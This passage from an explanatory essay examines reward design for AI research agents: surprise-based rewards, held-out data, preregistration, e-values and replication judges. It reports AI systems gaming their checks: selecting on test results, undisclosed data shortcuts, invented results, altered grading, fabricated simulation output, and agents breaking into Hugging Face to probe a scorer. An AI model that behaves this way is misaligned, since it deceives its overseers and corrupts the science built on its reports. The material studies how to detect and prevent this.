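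The charge for failure is what keeps out wild guesses. Suppose an agent makes 100 guesses like this one about unrelated matters, and the background is right about all of them. About two guesses succeed by luck and earn 6.4 nats between them, while the other 98 cost 66. If the designer pays for bold claims that survive and charges nothing for the rest, the agent keeps the 6.4 nats and has every reason to continue guessing. An agent that can hide its failures is in the same position. (One that may test a single claim repeatedly and stop when it is ahead also calls for error control over the whole series of tests.)

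The agent can't gain by exaggerating either, as long as it has no influence on the background. The reward is then the logarithmic score minus a number the agent can't change, so an honest probability is still the best one to report.

The reward does discourage long shots. Suppose the agent gives its hypothesis a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise trusts the background. If it forecasts the result at the hypothesis's full 50%, its expected reward is −0.41 nats. If it reports its actual belief, which blends the two views and comes to 6.8%, its expected reward is 0.04 nats. An agent with a promising hunch therefore does best by staying close to the background forecast, which is the timidity that Popper objected to. Information gain is a better incentive at this stage because it rewards testing the hunch whatever the result. The reward can switch to the log ratio once the hypothesis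 has some support.

### Who decides what was expected?

The reward depends on the background probability, so an agent that supplies this probability itself can gain by pretending to know less than it does. Suppose people already know that a result occurs 40% of the time. Against that background, a hypothesis that assigns the result a 50% probability has a slightly negative expected reward. If the agent reports a background of 2% instead, the same hypothesis earns an average of 0.88 nats per test, although it is less accurate than what people already knew.

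An overconfident background also distorts the reward. If the background treats rule A as certain, rule B earns about 655 nats for one 90-degree swing, enough to outweigh hundreds of ordinary discoveries. The designer should assign some probability to unexpected results in the background, or cap the reward for any one result.

A designer can avoid relying on the agent's own verdict by waiting for other people's experiments. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) has a language model derive about five predictions from each law it proposes, then checks them against recent papers. Where such papers existed, they supported 61% of the predictions from theories built on retrieved literature, and 34% of those from theories the model wrote from memory. A reward based only on the share of correct predictions would favour safe claims as much as bold ones. But the paper also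 has a model estimate beforehand how likely each prediction is, and a designer could use that estimate as the background probability. A correct prediction that already looked 95% likely would then earn at most 0.05 nats.

### AutoDiscovery: paying for a change of mind

A language model is an attractive source of expectations because it was trained on much of the existing knowledge, which in most fields nobody has written down as probabilities. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a discovery agent built on this idea. The agent receives a dataset and its description, but no research question. Language models propose a hypothesis about the data, write and run a Python program to test it, and check the analysis. The agent earns a reward if the result changes the model's judgement of whether the hypothesis is true.

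The reward is based on Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after a result. Unlike the log ratio, it doesn't require the hypothesis to succeed, because refuting a claim the model believed is as surprising as confirming one it doubted.

To measure belief, the software asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the result, and counts the *k*₁ answers of "true". It then shows the model the result, asks *n* more times and counts *k*₂. Each set of counts becomes a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that describes how strongly the data are likely to support the hypothesis:

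before: Beta(1 + *k*₁, 1 + *n* − *k*₁)

after: Beta(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂, 1 + (*n* − *k*₁) + (*n* − *k*₂))

The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the curve gets narrower as the counts grow. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, which is the average of ln(after/before) weighted by the later curve.

Suppose the model is sampled ten times before the test and ten times after it, and answers "true" twice before and nine times after. Its belief goes from Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25, to Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55. The divergence is about 2.4 nats.

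Agarwal and colleagues count a surprise only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model goes from leaning one way to leaning the other. Seven "true" answers after the test would have raised the mean only to 0.45, so the agent would earn nothing, even though the divergence would still be about 1.3 nats. The search also scores every surprise as 1, whatever its size. A hypothesis that goes from four "true" answers to six therefore earns as much as one that goes from none to ten.

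The agent uses this score to search a tree in which each hypothesis grows out of earlier ones and their results. To decide which branch to extend, it calculates

value = (surprises in branch / tests in branch) + *C* √(2 ln *N* / tests in branch)

where *N* is the number of tests under the parent and *C* sets how much the agent explores. With *C* = 1 and 100 tests under the parent, a branch with 20 surprises in 50 tests has a value of 0.83. A branch with one surprise in five tests has a value of 1.56, so the agent tries that one next. The term on the right is an exploration bonus based on visit counts.

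### What the surprises were worth

The researchers ran the agent on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses for each. Using GPT-4o, it found 5–29% more surprises than four other search methods and came first on 17 datasets. But with o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, a simpler search that always extends the best branch did equally well.

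When a search finds more of what it is rewarded for, that shows only that the search works. To test whether the surprises were meaningful to people, the researchers collected 1,620 hypotheses from searches with four different rewards. The three alternative rewards came from asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field rated each hypothesis.

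| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interest rating | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| "Is it surprising?" | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| "Is it interesting?" | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| "Is it useful?" | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The difference in surprise is very large, even among raters who knew the subject well (62% against 8–19%). Measuring a change of mind evidently works much better than asking the model for its opinion. But the raters found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. It could equally be because many of the surprises didn't matter, and we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

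In most of the surprises, the model expected a relationship that the data didn't show. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), which compares its own agent with AutoDiscovery, points out that a rejected hypothesis about some narrow detail can rank very high. The rejection does change the model's belief, but it may not change how anyone understands the phenomenon.

How language models choose hypotheses probably adds to this. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked researchers to judge ideas that 26 models had derived from their recent preprints. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that there is no effect, while people did so more freely. An agent that nearly always predicts an effect will be surprised whenever there isn't one.

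### Surprise without discovery

Surprise is easy to produce when the model has no information about a hypothesis. If it answers "true" exactly half the time beforehand, its mean starts at 0.5, and under AutoDiscovery's original rule any later answers that aren't also evenly split count as a surprise. The agent could collect surprises by asking about details nobody has an opinion about, such as whether the third column of a table correlates with the eighth.

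The team revised the system in February 2026, partly because yes-or-no answers overstate belief. A model that is 75% sure may say "true" nearly every time. The new version offers five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", plus "cannot comment", and rewards the change in the mean instead of counting crossings of 0.5. This removes the undue reward at exactly 0.5, but it favours ignorance in another way, because overturning a tentative belief brings a larger reward than overturning a firm one. Suppose the model says "definitely false" ten times before a test and "definitely true" ten times after it. With equal weight on both sets of answers, the mean rises from 0.08 to 0.50, a change of 0.42. If the model had declined to comment eight times beforehand and said "definitely false" only twice, the mean would have risen from 0.25 to 0.79, a change of 0.54.

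AutoDiscovery uses the reward only for search and never trains the model on it, so the reward cannot have taught the model to understate its prior knowledge. Training on the same reward would encourage that understatement. Comparing agents by their number of surprises would also favor the least informed agent.

Surprise measured from text has similar weaknesses. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) scores a paper by how improbable its wording is to a language model, and notes that the measure fails if the paper was in the model's training data. One example is the phrase "distortions-sensitive", which ranked among the most surprising 0.18% of words in its journal. The phrase may reflect an unusual finding or only odd wording, and a perplexity bonus would reward both.

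Bad analysis can bring even more reward than ignorance. Suppose the model rates 100 hypotheses as true, of which 90 are, and then rejects any that its analysis fails to support. A careful analysis that detects 95% of real effects and wrongly reports an effect in 5% of the other cases produces about 14 surprises, of which four or five are mistakes. A weak analysis that misses half the real effects produces about 54 surprises, of which 45 are mistakes, so the agent receives nearly four times as much reward for worse work.

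The danger is realistic because many datasets are small. One of AutoDiscovery's example outputs is a regression on 80 brain donors that tests for an interaction between education and the spread of Alzheimer's pathology. It found none, but the software warned that the variables might be too strongly correlated for the regression to separate their effects. A model that treated this result as evidence against an interaction could easily abandon a sound belief.

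People's surprise doesn't protect against such errors, because a person who holds the same sound belief will be just as surprised to see a test contradict it. The researchers checked 175 tests on one dataset, and their annotators judged about 98% of them to be valid and faithfully carried out. The annotators assessed whether each test was feasible and relevant and whether the code followed the plan. A test can meet all these criteria and still be too weak to detect the effect.

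### The same finding again and again

AutoDiscovery's original design prompts the model to assess each hypothesis without including what the run has already found. If the agent discovers that a fish's body size predicts its rate of evolution in one river basin, the same claim about the next basin can count as surprising again. Language models often produce duplicates anyway. In the study of preprint authors, models that don't reason before answering produced a narrow set of similar ideas.

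In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates the score. They showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses with their results, asked again what it expected, and counted a surprise only if the test still moved its belief by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. They therefore call about 37% of the original surprises spurious.

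This is a net figure. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, because they sometimes led the model to a wrong prediction. Experts in neuroscience and social science gave somewhat lower shares in a small check. They thought earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in one field and 8 of 32 in the other.

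When the researchers tried the obvious fix, rewarding only the corrected surprises, the agent found almost the same number of them as before. One likely reason is that the reward determined only which branch of the tree to extend. The agent then chose which hypothesis to test at random from a list the model had already written for that branch, so a better score couldn't help much.

They then changed that choice in three ways:

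- a filter drops a candidate if the earlier findings shift the model's expectation by more than 0.2, since the run has probably already implied the answer;
- of the candidates that remain, the agent takes the one least similar to its nearest earlier hypotheses;
- a duplicate check removes rewordings before the agent spends a test on them.

Each check catches hypotheses the others miss. The similarity measure can rate the opposite of a hypothesis the agent has just tested as new, but the filter removes it because the earlier result already reveals the answer. A rewording of an unsurprising hypothesis gets past the filter because the model's prediction hardly changes, but the duplicate check removes it.

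In runs of 500 hypotheses, the full method raised the corrected count of surprises by 30.62%, or about 41. The duplicate check accounts for roughly half of this, since the gain over the original search plus that check alone was 13.37%. With all three changes in place, using the corrected reward instead of the original made little difference.

The result suggests that a designer should look at how an agent generates and selects hypotheses before refining its reward. It is weaker evidence that the agent does better science, because the model that helped filter the hypotheses also counted the surprises, and no people judged the additional ones. If the earlier evidence was poor, the filter can also drop a hypothesis that deserves another test. A wrong result from an earlier analysis would shape what the agent expects from similar hypotheses.

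### How far can one trust a model's stated beliefs?

Bayesian surprise requires the model to have beliefs that are consistent with each other and change sensibly with evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested both properties in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. To test consistency, they looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives an event a probability of 60% and its opposite 50%, someone can sell it a bet on each for 1.10 in total and will have to pay out only 1.

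When the models answered questions about related events in separate conversations, their answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and type of error. When they answered within one conversation, the rate fell to three in 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4. The models could evidently apply the rules of probability when they could see their other answers.

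This matters for AutoDiscovery, which originally queried the model about each hypothesis separately. If a model gives a claim 60% in one conversation and its opposite 60% in another, any clear result will overturn one of the two beliefs, so an agent that tested both would be sure of a surprise. A model can also give the same event different probabilities depending on how it is worded, so an agent could look for the wording that gets the lowest probability.

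To test how well models update their beliefs, the researchers invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six laboratory measurements. They gave each model the exact probabilities linking classes to measurements, and compared its conclusions with those from Bayes' rule. The models did badly without step-by-step reasoning. After one measurement in a small example, Gemma 4 gave the most likely class a probability of 64%, when the correct figure was 97%. With reasoning, it got 97%.

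A more serious failure appeared in harder worlds, where the probabilities have no exact formula. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and it reported made-up output as if it were real. It assigned a probability of 85% to a class whose true probability was 26%. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its estimate for every class was within about 1.5 percentage points of the true probability.

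The AutoDiscovery team had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from a test on GPT-4o. The model initially gave a 96% probability that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it was given 25 facts in favor and 25 against, its estimate fell to 51%, as though the initial belief no longer counted. The team's formula gives 74%, which in their view respects the prior. But if the two sets of facts are equally strong, Bayes' rule for a claim that is either true or false leaves the probability at 96%. The formula roughly averages the initial belief with the answers given after the facts, so it reduces the overreaction but doesn't eliminate it.

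Filbry and colleagues argue that recent models with reasoning and tools may no longer need such formulas. Their evidence supports this for calculation. But in their protein worlds, the prompt supplied every probability the model needed, and researchers don't have such a list in real research. The study also did not test whether the starting beliefs were good, and a model can update perfectly from a badly wrong starting belief. A designer can therefore trust a current model to work out what a result implies, given stated assumptions and a way to run code, but has much less reason to trust what the model said it expected beforehand. Both the log ratio and Bayesian surprise depend on that earlier expectation.

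The alternative is to calculate the expectation instead of asking a language model for it. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write candidate hypotheses as explicit models, and uses Bayesian calculations to compare them and choose experiments. On four benchmarks, this method predicted more accurately and recovered the exact formula more often than letting the language model judge the evidence. Since an explicit model gives a probability for every result, a designer can calculate the log ratio directly. This works better for the pendulum, where both rules predict a number, than for the loosely worded claims about social data that AutoDiscovery often tests.

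## How can reward depend on real data, and how has that been gamed?

All of these rewards depend on measurements, so the designer has to choose where to get them. Simulation is the easiest source, but a simulator can only return what its programmers built into it. If the pendulum simulator contains rule A, every swing takes 2.006 s, apart from simulated noise. The agent could run a million 90-degree swings without finding any sign of rule B. If it proposed rule B anyway, the simulated data would contradict it, and the agent would lose reward even though rule B is correct for a real pendulum.

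A simulator that contains rule B still differs from a real pendulum. If it keeps the weight on a circular arc at every angle, it gives a period of about 4.9 s for a release at 170 degrees, but a real weight released there falls with the string slack. A real pendulum also loses height from one swing to the next because of air resistance, which neither rule includes. The agent can discover these differences only if its reward depends at some point on data from a real pendulum. A designer can arrange this with a validation condition, a check on real or held-out data that a result must pass before the agent receives any bonus for it.

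### Worlds with invented laws

Unlike in nature, the designer of a simulation knows the true laws and can check directly whether the agent found them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, ran an experiment of this kind, which it describes in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). ARIA built Albert, an agent in which several language models share the work. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another picks the experiment and decides when to stop, and a third operates the instruments.

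Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five simulated worlds, which covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had three to six instruments and about five rules, and behaved quite differently from Earth. The agency has kept the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. These figures come from the best of three runs, so a typical run probably did worse. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat rules they have already read. ARIA raises the concern that worlds built with a model's help may suit models too well.

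The agency counted correct rules and did not penalize wrong ones. This works as a rough measure of ability, but an agent trained on this score would do best by submitting every rule it could think of. Subtracting a point for each wrong rule would make a guess worthwhile only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. In early runs, the agents read the logs of previous attempts when they could find them, so the agency isolated the runs from each other.

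An invented world can only reward an agent for finding laws that somebody already knows. This makes it a good place to train an agent or study how it searches, but new knowledge has to come from measurements of the real world.

### Data the agent has not seen

The simplest validation condition uses data that the designer holds back. Suppose someone times 20 swings of a real string at angles between 10 and 90 degrees and stores the results where the agent can't read them. The agent gets the bonus for a rule only if the rule predicts these timings to within the measurement error. Rule A fails, and rule B passes as long as air resistance is small.

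This protection weakens with use, because every score gives the agent some information about the hidden data. Suppose the hidden data are 100 yes-or-no outcomes and the agent submits 1,000 rules that are pure guesses. An average rule gets 50 right, but the best of the thousand gets about 66. With 10,000 hidden outcomes, the best would get only about 51.6% right. A designer can limit this problem by hiding more data or allowing fewer submissions.

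In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found this kind of selection in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. Both systems run machine-learning experiments, write papers about them, and use an internal reward to decide which attempts to develop or report. The researchers wanted to know whether this reward depended on results from the test set, the data normally reserved for one final evaluation.

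They took 20 research projects and picked five attempts from each, ranked from best to worst on every measure. Then they made a copy and reversed only the test results, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. They had each system choose the best attempt ten times per project.

| | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the attempt with the best training results: original | 78.5% | 82.0% |
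| Same, with test results reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the attempt with the worst training results: original | 1.0% | 0% |
| Same, with test results reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test results, and AI Scientist-v2 relied on them heavily. A poor test result is a legitimate reason to distrust a method, so part of this shift is sensible. But once a system has chosen an attempt for its test result, that result no longer shows how well the method will do on new data and will tend to be too high. The remedy is to calculate the internal reward from validation data alone and use the test set only once, after the system has chosen an attempt.

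### Predictions recorded in advance

Hidden data can't protect against an agent that collects its own measurements and then decides which to use. Suppose the agent knows that a 5-degree swing takes 2.007 s and times 20 swings. If it keeps only the ten longest readings, their average will be about 0.008 s too high. The average of ten unselected readings has a standard error of 0.003 s, so the agent can report a deviation of more than two standard errors from the known period without inventing any readings.

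Recording the plan in advance prevents this. Before it takes a measurement, the agent has to store its prediction, the number of swings it will time and the analysis it will use in a file it can't change later. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

*InvDesMobility* (2026) applies a related rule to a search for new materials that proceeds in rounds. When the software chooses candidates for a round, it can use validation results only from earlier rounds. The project also counts submitted validation jobs separately from results good enough to learn from, so a calculation that merely finished isn't counted as a success. The validation consists of physics calculations, not laboratory measurements, so the project shows how to control when validation results are used, but not how well the predictions hold for real samples.

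An agent could still game advance recording by making too many predictions. For example, it could record 50 different periods for the 90-degree swing, from 2.00 to 2.49 s, and later cite only the one that proved correct. The designer therefore has to score every recorded prediction and penalize the wrong ones, as with bold claims.

### Testing until something works

Repeated testing causes a similar problem. If an agent tests a false claim at the 5% level in 20 separate experiments, it has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. If it can stop at the first success and collect the bonus, the reward encourages it to keep testing until a false claim passes.

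E-values allow an agent to keep testing without raising the risk of a false success. An e-value is a number, zero or larger, that the agent calculates from the data and that averages at most 1 if the claim is false. It works like the payout from a fair bet of one unit against the claim being false. The agent multiplies the e-values from successive experiments, as if it were betting all its winnings each time:

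*E* = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × *e*₃ × …

If the claim is false, the chance that *E* ever reaches 1/α is at most α, no matter how many experiments the agent runs or when it decides to stop. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Ma and colleagues used a test based on the same principle to reject a whole set of hypotheses.

Suppose the agent claims that rule B is right and rule A is wrong. It tests this by timing swings at 20 degrees, where the two rules' predictions differ by about one and a half times the timing error. The e-value of each timing is the probability of that timing under rule B divided by its probability under rule A. If rule B is right, a typical timing multiplies *E* by about 3.3, so *E* passes 20 after about three swings. If rule A is right, a typical timing cuts *E* to less than a third of its value.

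*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents a system called POPPER, after the philosopher, that automates such a series of tests. One agent derives a narrower claim that should hold if the main hypothesis is right, and designs an experiment that could refute it. Another agent carries out the experiment and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this striking if the narrower claim is false. POPPER turns the p-value into an e-value, combines it with the earlier ones and decides whether to continue. One standard conversion is

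*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, so two such results are enough to pass 20. A p-value of 0.05 gives only 2.2. A single experiment would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to pass 20, and the requirement is this strict because the test allows stopping at any time.

If the designer sets α at 5%, POPPER should accept no more than one in 20 of the false hypotheses it tests. But an agent that earns a bonus for every accepted hypothesis can gain by submitting more hypotheses, because 1,000 false ones could still produce up to 50 acceptances. To hold the chance of any false acceptance among those 1,000 to 5%, the designer would have to raise the acceptance threshold for *E* from 20 to 20,000.

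The guarantee also assumes that every p-value is valid. The POPPER paper tests the method on a fixed database and notes that it could also use laboratory experiments or simulations that give valid p-values. An agent that tries several analyses and reports only the best one breaks this assumption. If it picks the lowest of five independent p-values each time, *E* will typically pass 20 after about seven experiments even though the hypothesis is false. Analyses therefore need to be recorded in advance with e-values too, because e-values can't correct for analyses that the agent leaves out.

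### Replication as a training reward

Better statistics don't help if the apparatus is faulty or the analysis code contains an error. A designer can guard against both by withholding the bonus until someone else has obtained the same result. Repetition also removes many chance errors. When an agent tested 1,000 accepted rules at the 5% level, only about one in seven of the violations it reported was real. If a second team repeated these tests to the same standard, about six real violations and two or three false alarms would remain.

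Replication takes a lot of skilled work, and AI systems may be able to do some of it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called Faraday to replicate papers. It also introduces Replica, a collection of 310 tasks built from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor to reproduce the figure by running the experiment. That is often too little for the full experiment, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim.

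No formula can say whether a scaled-down experiment is faithful to the original, so the reward comes from a judge. For each task, a language model writes a rubric without having seen the missing figure. A second model then spends up to ten minutes examining the agent's code, its working record and the original figure, and it can run the code again. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of five things:

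- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
- how well the results support the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes;
- how well the agent used its limited computing time;
- whether it followed its instructions and did not cheat.

The reward is the average of the five scores. During training, the researchers averaged three judgments of each attempt to reduce noise. They also had the judge divide the credit among the agent's steps.

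Faraday is a fairly small model that directs OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a much larger model that writes most of the code. On 68 test tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on, Faraday beat both Codex working alone and Claude Opus 4.8 in 60% of cases. Its average score was 8% higher than Codex's and 6% higher than Claude's. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the instructions for Codex 24 times using the judge's feedback, but this hardly narrowed the gap. In one task, Codex could not get a network to learn and tried to set its connections by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

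How much these gains mean depends on how good the judge is. The researchers asked people with or close to a doctorate to rank the same attempts and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.19 between the judge and the experts, meaning they put about 60% of pairs in the same order. It was 0.30 between two experts, or about 65% of pairs, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. The researchers had picked tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed, so agreement is probably better on ordinary tasks. Even so, the judge's rankings match each other much more closely than they match the experts', and training could teach Faraday to produce work that the judge ranks highly but experts would not.

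The final comparison can't rule this out, because the same judge scored it. In a separate study of 41 cases in which the judge strongly preferred Faraday, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. This suggests that the judge's strongest preferences are often sound, but as Falck and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

The researchers suggest that judging whole attempts afterwards may lead to less gaming than using a formula set in advance, because the agent has no fixed target to exploit. They also hid the rubrics from Faraday during training. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, warns that when developers use a paired reviewer model to train a system or select its output, the reviewer's biases become the system's objective. Hiding the rubric doesn't prevent this, since the agent can learn the biases from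 the scores.

Replica also rewards the agent for confirming what a paper reports. An honest attempt that showed the paper to be wrong could receive nothing for resemblance or for supporting the claim, so even with full marks for everything else it would score 0.6, less than a mediocre confirmation could score. This may not matter much for well-known papers, most of which are presumably right. But if a designer uses replication to validate new results, the reward for a careful attempt should be the same whether or not the result replicates.

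### Results from the laboratory

Very few automated systems have had their results confirmed by physical experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* found nine systems in its collection that complete the whole loop from hypothesis to revised hypothesis. Seven of them complete it with a computer program or some other mechanical check, and the eighth is included only on its developers' own claim. Only the ninth, CAMEO, has external validation from physical experiments. It is a system for improving materials that dates from 2020, before research agents used language models.

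More recent projects have let laboratory results guide language-model agents over several rounds. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a target molecule. Laboratory tests against several targets showed that the strands were no longer selective, and many contained sequence patterns that bind to almost anything. The agents identified the cause from the raw sequencing data and switched to other families of structures to restore selectivity.

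Those unselective strands would have earned a high reward for binding to the intended target, and the reward would have been based on real measurements. The researchers found the problem only because they also tested the strands on molecules the strands were not supposed to bind. The equivalent for the pendulum would be to check that a rule does not also fit made-up timings, because a rule with enough adjustable constants to fit any set of timings has not explained the real ones.

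Besides determining the agent's reward, laboratory results can change what it studies next. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes this point and describes GALILEO, a system that looks for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that could work as drugs. Robots screen the candidates, researchers validate promising ones by hand, and the results change which targets and mechanisms the system pursues. If a designer uses the laboratory only to score the final result, the agent may spend months on a target that one early experiment would have ruled out.

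Waiting too long for real data is also risky when developers retrain an agent on its own accepted results. *NOVA* (2026) analyzes, in theory, systems that generate candidates, verify them, store the accepted ones and retrain on them. It finds that if the feedback isn't anchored to anything outside the system, retraining can entrench errors accepted early and suppress alternatives the system could originally have reached. Suppose the pendulum agent spends its first year in a simulator that contains rule A, and its developers retrain it on every rule that passes there. By the time it works with a real pendulum, it may hardly ever propose that the angle matters. The theory gives conditions under which this can happen, but not how often it does.

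### Why cheap results crowd out slow ones

If quick and slow results both earn rewards, an agent has good reason to produce only the quick ones. Suppose a confirmation in simulation takes a minute and earns 0.1, while a laboratory test takes 30 days and earns 100. An agent that can do only one thing at a time earns 144 a day from simulation and 3.3 a day from the laboratory. The laboratory result would have to earn 4,320 to match the simulation rate. Noise makes this worse, because if an experiment misses half the real effects, the agent can expect only half the reward for a correct hypothesis.

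In biomedicine, where tests are slow and costly, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues expect that agents will need to reason over days to months. Their review proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. The agent would then not choose between cheap and expensive tests. The record would also let a designer reward the agent for a hypothesis when the result arrives, even months later.

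Delay is an even greater obstacle in training than in search, because training requires so many attempts. Faraday's training ran for more than 460 steps, each with 80 attempts of up to an hour, for a total of about 37,000 attempts. If each attempt needed a month in a laboratory, 1,000 laboratories working in parallel would take about three years. For now, slow laboratory results are more useful for steering a search or checking a faster reward than for training a model directly.

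A designer can protect slow experiments by giving them a separate budget that simulation results can't use up. Deducting points for each experiment encourages the agent to experiment sparingly, but it can crowd out slow experiments even more. ARIA tried such a penalty in a second test, where Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible simulated material. The penalty was the same for every experiment, so it didn't favor one kind over another. In a real laboratory, where costs differ, an agent would avoid the expensive experiments unless they also earned more points.

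Random checks are another way to use a small laboratory budget. The agent receives its reward for the cheap result at once, and the laboratory tests one claim in 20, chosen at random. A false claim earns the reward if nobody checks it and incurs a penalty if the laboratory refutes it. Making false claims then lowers the agent's total reward on average only if the penalty is more than 19 times the reward. If the test is noisy, the penalty must be even larger, and the agent will sometimes be penalized for honest claims.

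### What research agents have done to their checks

Real data protect the reward only if the agent uses them. In the noisy-data test by Luo and colleagues, AI Scientist-v2 reported impossibly high accuracy. Neither it nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test set, but AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the supplied data, or generated its own, in five of 20 runs, and Agent Laboratory did so in two. Some of the papers did not disclose this. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues suspect that AI Scientist-v2's internal feedback favors quick solutions with high scores, so convenience may explain more of this behavior than any attempt to deceive.

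The researchers also asked the systems to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test their methods. The datasets had coded names that did not reveal their difficulty. When the instructions listed the best existing score for each dataset, AI Scientist-v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18.0% when the scores were not listed. This is the same problem as when an agent times only 5-degree swings. Agent Laboratory instead chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of cases, whatever they were, which is careless but does not raise its score. The study found no evidence that either system picked whichever performance measure made its results look better.

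Both systems date from 2025. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for gaming by agents built on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in 13 long machine-learning projects. When the instructions explicitly prohibited gaming, the agents rarely did it, and only in a few ways, such as inventing results or reporting only the best of several random runs. A language model screened the records and people checked what it found, which left 41 cases that arose naturally. That figure is only a count, so it doesn't show how common gaming is. The researchers also inserted gaming into another 128 records to test whether monitors could find it.

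Li and colleagues sort the behavior into eight forms. The table gives an equivalent for the pendulum agent.

| Form | What the pendulum agent would do |
|---|---|
| Invented results | Report timings of swings that never took place |
| Altered grading | Change the program that compares its rule with the timings |
| Leaked answers | Use the held-back timings to fit its rule |
| Omitted results | Leave out swings that contradict its rule |
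| Substituted material | Time a simulated pendulum instead of the real string |
| Skipped work | Submit an old rule as a new one |
| Fitting known features of the test | Tune its rule to the angles the examiner always uses |
| Exploiting the measure | Confirm a limit with timings too imprecise to reveal a failure |

If an independent examiner times a real string with separate equipment, the agent gains nothing from inventing results, altering the grading or substituting a simulation. Fresh timings at new angles guard against leaked answers and tuning to the test. Detecting omitted results requires a record of every swing, and detecting skipped work requires a comparison with earlier submissions. Real data can't solve the last problem in the table, because the imprecise timings are real too, so the designer has to change what the agent is rewarded for.

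All of this assumes that the agent can't access the evaluator's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A designer therefore has to protect the scoring method as well as the held-back data.

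Luo and colleagues recommend that developers log every step of an automated project and that journals require the logs and code along with the paper. To test this, they gave a language model 800 cases, half of which contained one of four flaws, including data leakage and selection on test results. They had inserted some of the flaws by hand. With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the flawed projects but also flagging 30% of the sound ones.

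Those false alarms would matter more in practice, where fewer projects may be flawed. If one project in ten had such a flaw, the model would flag about 348 of every 1,000 projects, but only 78 of those would be flawed. A flag is a good reason for a person to check the logs, but a designer who withheld the reward after every flag would mostly punish honest work. The researchers add that such an audit may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs.

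## Can the bonuses be combined into a reward that resists gaming?

A designer will probably want several bonuses at once, since none of them covers every failure. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁ × scale + *w*₂ × distinction + *w*₃ × replication

Suppose the agent earns 1 for replication if a second laboratory confirms its claim and 0 otherwise. So far it has only timed swings of up to 10 degrees. If it times a swing at 90 degrees, it earns 2.20 for scale, 1 for separating rules A and B, and 1 for replication. If it releases the pendulum at 170 degrees, it earns 2.83 for scale. The string goes slack, so the timing tests neither rule, but the agent claims the result refutes rule A and earns 1 for distinction. The second laboratory notices the slack string and rejects the claim, so the agent earns 0 for replication.

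| How the terms combine | 90-degree swing | 170-degree release |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, all weights 1 | 4.20 | 3.83 |
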